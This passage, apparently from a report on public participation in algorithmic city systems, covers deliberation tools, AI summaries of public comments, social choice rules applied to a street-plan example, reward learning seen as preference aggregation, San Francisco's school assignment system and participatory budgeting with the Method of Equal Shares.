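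The tuning method, direct preference optimisation, could not use these distinctions because it needs a winner and a loser in every pair. The researchers therefore left out the neutral answers and settled each remaining pair by a majority of the three criteria shown. A picture that won on comfort and invitingness but lost on accessibility counted as the better one. This could remove a problem such as a missing ramp from the data, even though nobody had decided that ramps mattered less.

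### A register of contested values

Disagreement that survives discussion needs similar care. If police reassure one resident and frighten another, an average score of "fairly safe" describes neither of them. Mushkani proposes that cities keep a "value register", a dated public record of each criterion a system uses. It would define the criterion and give it one of three labels:

- **Benchmarkable:** residents agree well enough for the city to set a standard. Accessibility is a likely candidate in Montréal.
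- **Contested:** the city must report results separately for different groups and may not fold them into one score. Inclusivity would go here.
- **Out of scope:** the data cannot show it. Street photographs, for example, rarely show harassment.

The register would also list forbidden uses, such as directing enforcement with a map of unwelcoming streets. A separate log would record the positions people still held after discussion, and their reasons.

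Standing groups of residents, which Mushkani calls deliberative cells, would keep the register up to date. Each would have 12 to 18 members, mostly picked by a lottery designed to reflect the city's diversity, with a few seats for organisations. Members would meet every quarter and receive pay, childcare and translation. The cells could change a criterion's label and recommend pausing a system, but a council committee would have to approve major changes to the system's purpose. In Arnstein's terms, the cells would have real power over the measurements and mostly advisory power over the system.

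The proposal is sensible, particularly the rule against averaging contested criteria, but it is still a design. Mushkani acknowledges that no city has tested it through a full cycle of purchase, complaints, updates and shutdown. The cells would be small. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the city, a purely random cell of 15 has a 46 per cent chance (0.95^15) of including none of its members. Reserving a seat guarantees the group a member but leaves that one person to speak for everyone in it.

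Samples of this size can reveal residents' concerns but can't reliably show how common they are. One wheelchair user can establish that a flight of steps blocks the way. But if 6 of 12 people in a random sample like a street, the share of all residents who like it could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 79 per cent. Montréal's sample was not random, which adds further uncertainty.

### Polis and AI mediators

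Online tools can involve far more people. On Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike, then picks out statements that divide the groups or win support in all of them. Statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree are very useful to a council. The sizes of the groups are less useful, because they depend on who shared the link. Votes leave out reasons, as Tessler and colleagues point out. Two people can vote against the same bus lane, one because they think it goes too far and the other because they think it doesn't go far enough.

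Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier built the Habermas Machine, a system that works from people's reasons and is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph of opinion. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the top-ranked statement. Members criticise it, and the system drafts a revised version.

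In the experiments, participants preferred these statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised drafts gave minority views somewhat more weight than that. The team found similar shifts in opinion on some topics in a demographically representative British sample. These results are good evidence that AI can help a small group find words it can accept. They are weaker evidence that AI can help with a dispute over a traffic signal plan, where residents could all endorse "safe and efficient streets" and still have to decide who waits at the lights.

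AI can also help before people meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian et al., 2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three to one of three activities before an online discussion. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The discussion topics included live facial recognition by police.

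Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than those after the video, and 0.27 higher than those after the written questions. The gain was modest but inexpensive, and it came mainly from groups whose members disagreed. The same language model was both the chatbot and the judge of the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to habits it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found them reliable. The participants were paid members of an online panel with a median age of 34, so the trial doesn't show how a city could reach people who would never join one.

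These tools do little for people who are short of time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back. One response is to replace the other people in the discussion with AI agents. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports an experiment, completed by 814 people, that included a process in which each participant debated a policy with four AI agents playing invented characters. The experiment mainly measured how satisfied participants were and how fair they found the procedure. But a participant could be satisfied with such a debate even if the characters were nothing like the neighbours they stood in for. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging these tools by the quality of deliberation instead of by users' satisfaction.

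### Summaries and simulated residents

A city that receives thousands of comments will probably want a language model to summarise them, much as Futian's agents already sort complaints. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions that Americans wrote about ten public questions. The summaries consistently covered minority views less well than majority ones, and the order of the comments affected the result. Newer models may do better than those tested.

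A second chatbot would be a poor check on the first. When general-purpose models rated summaries, their scores never correlated above 0.4 with human ratings. A model trained specifically for the task reached about 0.48, which is enough to detect a pattern across many summaries but not to check a single one reliably. A city could instead send the draft summary to a sample of the commenters, ask whether it includes their view, and compare the answers by neighbourhood.

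Simulating residents with language models would spare the city from collecting comments, but it could miss concerns that real residents would raise. *DOCKET* (2026) compared what language models and people say about proposed federal rules in the United States. Sixty per cent of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of the people's. Only 0.8 per cent of the models' claims came from personal experience. No single group of real commenters raised every concern, so all the groups were needed to cover the full range. People may write differently about a bus timetable than about a federal rule, but the models almost entirely left out the kind of personal experience that the wheelchair user's daughter or son at the foot of the stairs was offering.

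Before relying on simulated residents, let alone on models that cast votes for people, a city should put the same questions to real residents and compare the answers group by group. A simulation can match the overall total and still get each group wrong. In the inspection example, 70 per cent of the tenants who replied and 30 per cent of the homeowners were in favour, which gave a weighted total of 54 per cent. A simulation in which 54 per cent of each group was in favour would give the same total but show no conflict between tenants and homeowners. The comparison will be least reliable for people who rarely answer surveys, because the city has few real answers from them.

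## Choosing a rule for combining conflicting preferences

Even if a city knew exactly what every resident wanted, it would still have to turn conflicting preferences into one decision. An aggregation rule is a procedure for doing this. Different rules can produce different decisions from the same preferences, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the quality of the survey used to collect them. A city that trains software on residents' preferences also applies an aggregation rule, even if nobody deliberately chose it.

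### Six rules applied to one street

Suppose 100 residents are choosing among three plans for a street. X keeps the most room for cars, Z gives the most room to buses and pedestrians, and Y is in between. Each resident scores each plan from 0 to 10, and the residents fall into three groups.

| Group | Residents | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 35 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
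| C | 20 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

A utility is a number that represents how good an option is for someone. We use residents' scores as a proxy for utility, and uᵢ(p) is the score that resident i gives plan p.

| Rule | What it measures for plan p | X | Y | Z | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Number of residents who rank p first | 45 | 20 | 35 | X |
| Pairwise majority | Number of rivals that p beats one to one (the winner must beat them all) | 0 | 2 | 1 | Y |
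| Borda count | Σᵢ (number of plans that resident i ranks below p) | 90 | 120 | 90 | Y |
| Sum of utilities | Σᵢ uᵢ(p) | 325 | 450 | 540 | Z |
| Maximin | minᵢ uᵢ(p), the score of the worst-off resident | 1 | 3 | 2 | Y |
| Nash welfare | Πᵢ uᵢ(p), the product of all the scores (shown as its 100th root) | 2.24 | 4.34 | 4.22 | Y |

X wins under plurality although the other 55 residents all rank it last. Y has the fewest first choices, but it beats X by 55 to 45 and Z by 65 to 35. Z wins on the sum because group B likes it so much.

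An official who had seen these scores could get any of the three plans adopted by choosing the rule that selects it. A council should therefore choose the rule before anybody sees the scores.

The sum, Nash welfare and maximin are closely related. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe them as settings of a single formula, which economists usually write as:

Σᵢ uᵢ(p)^(1−α) ÷ (1−α)

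The number α measures how much the city dislikes inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, letting it approach 1 gives Nash welfare, and letting it grow without limit gives maximin. In the street example, the winner changes from Z to Y when α reaches about 0.88.

### What one resident's ten is worth

Group B may have given Z a ten because its members can barely use the street today, or because they tend to give extreme scores. If a point from B is really worth only 0.6 of a point from anyone else, B's scores should be multiplied by 0.6. Y then has a sum of 408 and Z has 400, so Y wins. Z wins only if B's points are worth at least about 0.63 of everyone else's, and a council that picks Z on the sum is assuming that they are.

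Plurality, pairwise majority and Borda are unaffected, since they use only the order in which residents rank the plans. Nash welfare still selects Y, because the change multiplies every plan's product by the same number, 0.6³⁵. Maximin switches from Y to Z because group B's score for Y falls to 1.8, below the 2 that group A gives Z.

Nash welfare has a different weakness. Its result depends on where each person's scale starts. If group A had added one point to all three of its scores, Z would have won, whereas the winner by sum would have stayed the same because every plan would have gained 45 points. So a city that uses Nash welfare has to define zero. In bargaining theory, zero is what people get if they fail to agree, which for a street might mean leaving it as it is. But then anyone a plan makes worse off has a negative score, and multiplying the scores no longer gives a meaningful ranking.

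Putting everybody on a standard scale does not settle the choice either, because two methods that both sound fair pick different plans. If each resident's favourite plan counts as 1 and their least favourite as 0, Y wins by about 62 to 51. If each resident instead has one point to divide among the plans in proportion to their scores, Z wins by about 40 to 35.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over uncertain outcomes, and the decision-maker's, are consistent enough to represent with a utility function. He showed that if the decision-maker also respects every unanimous preference, it must be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a version that treats people symmetrically,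 so that everyone's utility counts equally. But Harsanyi's theorem does not establish whether B's ten and A's six are on the same scale, so a city that accepts it still has to decide how to compare one resident's points with another's.

Some comparisons are easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that one person's severe illness clearly outweighs another's inconvenience of wearing a mask. A city can also avoid some difficult comparisons by adding up things it can measure, such as injuries or minutes of waiting. A minute of waiting in the rain with a small child may still be worse than a minute in a car, but residents can at least see what the city counted and argue about it.

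### Arrow's theorem

Rules that use only rankings avoid the problem of comparing scales, but they have a problem of their own. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete collective ranking, free of cycles, while meeting all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
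- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

In practice, independence is usually the condition that fails. Plurality puts X ahead of Y in the street example, but if the city drops Z from the ballot, Y beats X by 55 to 45. The Borda count can fail when a plan is added. Suppose a consultant adds a copy of X with uglier benches, which everyone ranks just below X. Group A now ranks two plans between X and Z instead of one, so X gains points. X's total rises to 190 and Y's only to 175, so X wins even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y.

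Pairwise majority would still pick Y, but sometimes it produces no winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, here called P, Q and R. Majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. The Borda count picks R. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, picks P. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks Q.

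Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way to rank three or more options from residents' rankings alone. Whoever draws up the ballot will have some power over the result, so residents should be able to add options and object to near-copies. The theorem does not rule out a fair vote between two options, and it has less force when residents' preferences follow a pattern. In the street example, the plans run from most to least room for cars, and everybody likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite, so majorities cannot form a cycle. The theorem also does not apply to the sum of utilities, which uses more information than rankings contain.

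### Misreporting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

So far we have assumed that residents report their preferences honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a voting rule can rarely guarantee honesty. Their result covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, where voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one voter's ranking always decides the winner, or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

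For example, X wins the plurality vote if everyone votes honestly, and group C likes X least. If group C's 20 members vote for Z instead of their favourite, Y, Z beats X by 55 to 45, and the group gets a plan it scores 5 instead of 1. The theorem concerns a voter acting alone, who will seldom change the result among 100 people, but a neighbourhood association could easily organise 20.

Lying can also backfire. Under the Borda count, group A might rank Y last to stop it from winning, but then Z, its least favourite plan, would win.

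People can also exaggerate their scores. Under the sum, group A could make Y beat Z by 675 to 540 by claiming that Y deserves a ten. Conitzer and colleagues show how the median resists this. Suppose two people rate something 6 and a third rates it 3, so the average is 5. If the third person gives it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to their true rating, but the median stays at 6. This makes the median a good rule for choosing a number, such as a speed limit, when everyone wants the result as near as possible to their own ideal. It would not help residents choose among three street plans that differ in many ways.

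The theorem also permits rules that use chance. A random dictatorship draws one resident by lot and does what that person wants, so nobody gains by lying. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a single AI model can reproduce this lottery on average by varying its answers. But they also prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. The worst case is a small group with very strong preferences and a large majority that mildly wants the opposite. A kerb ramp that a few wheelchair users strongly want and most residents mildly oppose is roughly such a case.

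A city should still ask residents what they want, even though some may exaggerate. The theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate exist, but not that they are common or easy to spot. Where the city can measure what it cares about, such as waiting time, it can rely less on what residents claim.

### Rights, access and minimum service

A sum allows many small gains to outweigh any loss. Suppose removing a kerb ramp makes room for a turning lane. If 2,000 drivers each gain 0.1 points and three wheelchair users each lose 10, the total rises by 170, so the city removes the ramp. Counting each wheelchair user seven times would reverse that decision, but if the number of drivers grew by 10 per cent, the total would again be higher without the ramp.

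A constraint avoids this by excluding every plan without a ramp before the system adds up residents' preferences. Legal rights, such as the San Francisco tenant's right to insist on a warrant, need to be constraints. The case is almost as strong for disability access, because someone who cannot get onto the pavement is excluded from the street, and the people affected will nearly always be a small minority. Setting a floor of basic service takes more judgement, because an hourly bus may be enough for someone to keep a job in one district but useless in another.

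Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for systems that can mix their options, the best policy under a set of floors is also the best policy under a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. In the street example, a rule that nobody may end up below 3 excludes X and Z, which leaves only Y. The weighted sum would also choose Y if each member of group A counted as slightly more than 1.67 people.

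But the weight needed to keep group A above the floor depends on the size of each group. If each member of A counts twice, Y beats Z by 675 to 630. If 15 more people like those in group B then move in, Z wins by 780 to 720 at the same weight, and group A falls below the floor again. The city would have to keep recalculating the weight as the population changed, but the council would not have to reset the floor.

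Floors reduce the total score, here by 90 points, or a sixth of Z's total. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this effect using the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot answers. Maximising the total left some people worse off than a model that answered at random. Floors prevented such harm, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, mainly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced the welfare of others. A floor can also be impossible to meet. If the floor in the street example were 4, no plan would qualify, and the council would have to lower the floor or pay for a better plan.

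### Extra weight for the worse off

Above the floor, a city can still give more weight to gains for worse-off residents. Supporters say that help is more urgent for people who have less. Strict utilitarians reply that if the scores already measure how much someone's life improves, a two-point gain should count the same whoever receives it, and extra weight counts the same need twice.

This disagreement is old. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Harsanyi thought they would maximise average utility, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst off.

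Moore and colleagues asked Americans recruited online, about 100 for each version of the survey, to choose the "best compromise" among health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. For example, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, $203 to $153, but the equal one has the higher Nash welfare. In cases where the two rules gave different results, 54 per cent of answers matched Nash welfare and 17 per cent matched the sum. When participants also saw charts of the options, 67 to 76 per cent of answers matched Nash welfare.

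Participants also preferred Nash welfare to maximin when the two rules led to different outcomes. This suggests that people want to give some priority to the worse off, but don't want the choice to depend only on the worst-off person. However, the word "compromise" probably pushed participants towards equal splits, and none of them were affected by the result.

For a city, the more practical objection to giving the worst off extra weight is that people who are worst off on one measure may not be badly off in general. A resident who gives a street plan a score of 1 might be wealthy. Extra weight is easier to defend when the city has independent evidence of need, such as disability or overcrowding.

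### Losing every time

A rule that is fair for one decision can become unfair when a city uses it repeatedly. Suppose the same 60 per cent of residents disagree with the other 40 per cent on each of ten equally important local projects. Under majority rule, the larger group wins all ten. Choosing the option with the highest total score across residents gives the same result if each resident scores one point for winning and none for losing. Software makes this worse because it may apply a narrow majority's preference to thousands of cases in a row.

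One remedy is to judge the whole series instead of each decision. If the majority gets t of the ten projects, Nash welfare over the series is:

t⁶⁰ × (10 − t)⁴⁰

This is largest when 60 ÷ t = 40 ÷ (10 − t), which gives t = 6. The majority gets six projects and the minority four, in proportion to their numbers. Maximin would give each group five.

The city can also do this one project at a time, by keeping a running total of points for each group and choosing the project that raises the product most. If both groups start with one point, so that the product is never zero, the minority wins the second, fifth, seventh and tenth projects. The Method of Equal Shares has a similar aim for budgets, and gives each resident an equal share of the money to put towards projects they support.

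Balancing wins and losses over time requires somebody to keep a running total. If the transport, parks and housing departments each hold their own votes, the same neighbourhood could lose all of them without any department noticing. Balancing also assumes that the projects are about equally important, and a group might exaggerate its losses to get the next turn. It cannot apply to rights. A minority that wins a ramp this year should not have to give it up next year because it is the majority's turn.

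### Should social choice guide AI alignment?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should make these choices openly, because they already make them implicitly. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their views somehow. Conitzer and colleagues propose, for example, having jurors rank the same answers and combining their rankings with a stated rule before training. They expect this to be fairer, miss fewer important considerations and win more public support.

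Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, standard reward learning ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, by how often people prefer each answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Training can therefore go wrong in the same way as the street vote with the copied plan, and chatbots often produce near-copies. Some developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice. This changes the rule to one that ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, even though it looks like harmless data cleaning.

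Real reward models are simpler than this ideal because they score answers by shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above a second even when every person prefers the second, which no standard voting rule does.

### How far training can miss the best average

A city might hope that the resulting system at least does well for the average resident. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how badly this can fail. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method actually delivers, in the worst case. (In the street example, choosing Y when Z has the highest total gives a ratio of 540 ÷ 450 = 1.2.)

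Their model includes a number, β, for how reliably people choose the option they like better. Utilities run from 0 to 1. At β = 5, somebody who values two options at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99 per cent of the time, while somebody who sees a difference of only 0.2 does so 73 per cent of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

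At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only 39 per cent of the best average. More data will not help, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but gives little information about how strongly. In the proof, a small minority loves one option and everyone else very slightly prefers the others. The group sizes make every vote a tie, so no method can identify the option the minority loves.

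An alternative called Nash learning achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. Standard training has a worse guarantee, because its distortion is at least about β when β is large. When developers keep the model close to the original, as they usually do, its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

These are worst cases, and measured losses are much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and gave each method only one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. Training on everyone's preferences together raised the overall average but left some groups worse off than no training at all. A method that learned which coffees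 to serve to which groups reduced the distortion to 1.08.

That solution is useful for a city chatbot, which can give short answers to one resident and detailed ones to another. It cannot help with the design of a street, which all residents share. In that case, it is better to collect richer information about residents' preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population and then maximise whatever objective the designer chooses, including Nash welfare. A city can easily do this if it keeps each resident's answers together instead of pooling them with everyone else's.

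### The case for negotiated standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making combined preferences the goal of alignment at all. People's answers mix what is good for them with what they think is right, so adding the answers up may measure neither. If a driver scores a bus lane highly for the sake of bus passengers, the total counts the passengers' interests twice, because it already includes their own scores. Majorities can also be insensitive to harms they do not suffer, and people may never agree on one scale for comparing everyone's gains and losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning systems with standards that the affected people negotiate, and giving some of them a veto where appropriate.

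Some of these arguments apply better to a single AI serving all of humanity than to a city. For example, the paper questions whether any developer would build a system impartial between everyone on earth, but a city council already has a duty to serve all its residents. The point about standards is a good one, though, because much of what residents want from a traffic system is that it obeys agreed rules, such as a minimum crossing time, and they can debate a crossing time more easily than a utility function.

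Negotiation needs a fallback for when it fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would hypothetically accept, or letting each party run its own system where this does little harm to others. Neither suggestion helps much with a disputed street, because the residents have actually failed to agree and cannot each have their own street. The council will then vote or weigh up the scores, so it will need an aggregation rule. Conitzer's proposal and Zhi-Xuan's can be combined reasonably well if negotiated standards become the constraints and the council uses a stated rule to choose among the remaining options.

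### Matching the rule to the decision

The table leaves out plurality voting. With two options it is the same as majority voting, and with three or more it can select a plan that most residents rank last.

| Decision | Suitable rule | Reason | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to keep a system, yes or no | Majority vote, within legal limits | Nobody gains by voting against their real preference | Mild and strong preferences count the same |
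| One street plan out of several | Pairwise majority, with a method for breaking cycles agreed beforehand | Adding a copy of a losing plan cannot change the winner | The winning majority may barely care |
| A single number, such as a speed limit | Median of the values residents want | Exaggeration does not pay | People far from the median have little influence |
| Which buildings to inspect first | Sum of the injuries prevented, with a minimum for each district | Injuries provide a common unit | Records may miss harm in some districts |
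| Ramps, crossing times and basic bus service | Constraints, with maximin to decide which gap to close first | Other people's gains cannot override them | The budget may not cover them all |
| A series of neighbourhood projects | Nash welfare over the series, or the Method of Equal Shares | A minority wins some of the time | The projects may not be equally important |
| The style of a city chatbot's answers | Separate settings for different groups | Residents do not have to share one style | The facts could start to differ as well as the style |

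## Letting residents' rankings and votes decide

Some public bodies go further than consulting residents by putting their rankings or votes into software and normally accepting the result. Families' ranked lists can determine which child goes to which school, votes can determine which projects get public money, and statistical models of individual people can be used to vote on their behalf. Officials still choose what residents can rank or vote on, and that choice often matters as much as the rule for combining the answers.

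### How San Francisco assigns school places

Since 2011, families applying to the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) have been able to rank as many of its elementary schools as they like. If a school has too few seats, some children have priority. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) gives the order used since 2014, which starts with younger siblings of current pupils, then local children who attended a nearby preschool, then children from areas where schools have the lowest test scores, then other children who live nearby. A random draw breaks ties.

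Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, identify the matching method as a version of top trading cycles. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The software links each child to their favourite school that still has a seat, and each school to the child with the highest priority there.
2. Wherever the links form a loop, every child in the loop gets the school they are linked to.
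3. The software removes those children and seats, then repeats the process.

Suppose Ana has top priority at Oak School but prefers Elm, while Ben has top priority at Elm but prefers Oak. The links form a loop, so Ana gets Elm and Ben gets Oak. When the process ends, no child can get a better place without another getting a worse one. Families also cannot gain by submitting a false ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because the method assumes that each family cares only about its own child's place.

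### Why the system missed its goals

The district wanted to reduce racial isolation, give children fair access to good schools and make the process transparent and predictable. By 2018 the school board had found that segregation had increased since the system began, and it voted unanimously to start designing a new one (SFUSD (2018)). To find out why, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents and studied 128 Reddit posts and the records of 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

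The system's objective did not fit the goal of diversity well. The software satisfies families' rankings as far as it can, but families of different races and incomes tended to rank different schools, so the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. It is harder to say how much of the increase in segregation the system caused, because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of changes in the city's population.

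The results for children from areas with low test scores show how misleading a count of first choices can be:

| 2017 applicants | Children with this priority | Other children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average number of schools ranked | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Pupils meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

The children with priority nearly always got their first choice, but they still joined schools with lower results than the ones other children attended. Results were lower still at their neighbourhood schools, where on average only 31.6 per cent of pupils met the standard, and the schools they joined were about halfway between the two. Test scores are a rough measure of what a school offers, since they also reflect pupils' circumstances, but the system does seem to have given these children some access to stronger schools.

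Families found it hard to predict which school their child would get, because their chances at a school depended on how everyone else ranked it and the odds were hard to find. Some schools did not have enough seats for all the children in their own attendance area. Some parents recommended listing as many schools as possible, and others recommended only two. A short list could not improve a child's chances at the schools on it, but it raised the risk that the list would run out and the district would place the child in a programme the family did not choose.

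None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," one said, although the algorithm uses chance only to break ties. Parents also thought the complexity favoured families with time to research schools and work out strategies. The 12 who gave their details all lived in households with at least one university graduate, and none was Black, so the interviews reveal little about the views of many of the families the priority was meant to help.

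*Algorithmic School Assignment, Neoliberalism, and the Meaning of Fairness*, a 2026 conference paper based on surveys and interviews with San Francisco parents, reports that they disagreed about both what fairness means and whether the assignment system was fair. Ranking schools helped the results seem legitimate to them. Their acceptance does not prove that the assignments are fair, as with the students who commented too late to change anything.

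### San Francisco's retreat from choice

In December 2020 the board adopted a plan to limit families' choices to zones, which the district later expected to introduce in autumn 2026 (SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy*). On 13 October 2026 the board instead voted 5–2 for a system that would guarantee every child a place near home and still let families apply to citywide programmes such as language immersion. The final vote is due on 13 April 2027, and the system would start with children enrolling in 2028–29, according to district announcements quoted by Roth (2026) in *School choice in San Francisco*.

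The San Francisco school board rejected an option that would have guaranteed families a local place and let them apply to other schools with space. In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72 per cent said this option would meet their needs, compared with 48 per cent for the one the board chose (Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). The survey was probably an optional online form, so it may over-represent parents who have the time to benefit from choice.

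Board members who backed the change argued that choice lets families with more time and resources seek stronger schools, while schools in poorer neighbourhoods struggle to fill their places. Parents at the meeting worried that limiting choice would hurt lower-income families and those in the city's south-east. Both concerns are reasonable. In 2017, about three-quarters of the children who had priority because they lived in a low-scoring area enrolled at a school outside such areas. Under the new system, many children like them will depend on their local school improving. The district has promised to invest in neglected neighbourhoods, but many families doubt the plan will work, as Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*.

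### Can a fair rule make up for poor options?

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use San Francisco to argue that combining people's preferences cannot make a poor set of options legitimate. They say that systems like San Francisco's rest on three doubtful assumptions: that people have fixed preferences, that those preferences capture everything they need, and that some combination of them is best for the group.

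A mother without a car may rank a nearby school first because she can't get her child to a better one. If she gets the nearby school, the software counts her as fully satisfied. A council of African American parents wanted the district to create good programmes in neglected neighbourhoods, but parents can't make such a request through a ranked list. Robertson, Albiston and colleagues warn in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* that a district may also misread the lists and assume that families haven't heard of better schools when they actually need transport.

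Rankings can be a good way to share out the available seats even when those seats are not good enough. If the district adds a bus route but keeps the software as it is, the mother may rank a better school first and get it, so a high rate of first choices cannot show that the options were good enough. If the district instead keeps the same schools but assigns children by address, many of those who did not list their local school would probably be worse off. In 2013–14, that group made up 54 per cent of kindergarten applicants.

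The argument is also weaker against systems that combine rankings with limits. Lo and colleagues simulated several policies for San Francisco. According to the summary Roth quotes, citywide choice with reserved seats and priority by distance could reduce segregation more than zones would, though it would be less predictable. So the district could pursue diversity without giving up ranked lists.

Residents still need a way to change the options. Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families rate features such as distance or language programmes, vote on the order of priorities, and discuss the system's design together. A simpler addition would be a box on the form for "none of these is good enough", with space for a reason. The district could then pass the answers to whoever sets bus routes and school budgets.

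### Participatory budgeting and equal shares

Participatory budgeting gives residents more control over the options, because they can usually propose projects as well as vote on them. City staff check which proposals are feasible before residents vote. Most cities then fund the projects with the most votes until a fixed budget runs out.

Suppose a city has €100,000 to spend, every project costs €20,000, and 100 residents vote. Sixty of them approve the same five projects in the north, and the other 40 approve the same two in the south. If the city funds the projects with the most votes, it funds all five in the north and neither of the two in the south, so 40% of the voters get nothing they approved.

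The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here €1,000. A project can go ahead only if its supporters can pay for it together. They split the cost equally, except that anyone who cannot afford a full share pays whatever they have left. The software funds the project that costs its supporters least per person, deducts their payments and repeats the process.

| Round | Project funded | Cost per supporter | Left per northern voter | Left per southern voter |
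| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | North 1 | €333 | €667 | €1,000 |
| 2 | North 2 | €333 | €333 | €1,000 |
| 3 | North 3 | €333 | €0 | €1,000 |
| 4 | South 1 | €500 | €0 | €500 |
| 5 | South 2 | €500 | €0 | €0 |

Equal shares funds three northern projects and two southern ones, in proportion to the number of voters in each area. If each voter gets one point for every funded project they approved, equal shares produces a total of 260 points, fewer than the 300 produced by counting votes.

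Usually some money is left over. If the split were 70 to 30, the northerners could pay for three projects and the southerners for one, leaving each group with €10,000. Neither group could afford another project, although the city would still have €20,000. One common solution is to pretend that everyone has slightly more money and run the method again, raising the amount until the chosen projects use up the real budget or the next increase would push their cost above it. In this example, the north would get the fifth project once each voter had about €1,143. The city should choose its rule for leftovers before the vote, since the rule can decide who gets the last project.

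Wieliczka in Poland used equal shares in 2023 to distribute a million złoty. Aarau, a Swiss city of about 22,000 people, used it the same year for a budget of 50,000 francs. The 1,703 people who took part there each divided ten points among projects. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* that equal shares funded 17 of the 33 projects, whereas the usual method would have funded seven. The budget was the same under both methods, so funding more than twice as many projects does not mean that residents got more than twice as much. The 17 projects cost less than 3,000 francs each on average.

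*Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on many past votes and found that equal shares would have been considerably fairer. Comparisons like this assume that people would have proposed and approved the same projects under a different rule. With equal shares, residents might propose smaller projects because those would have a better chance of being funded.

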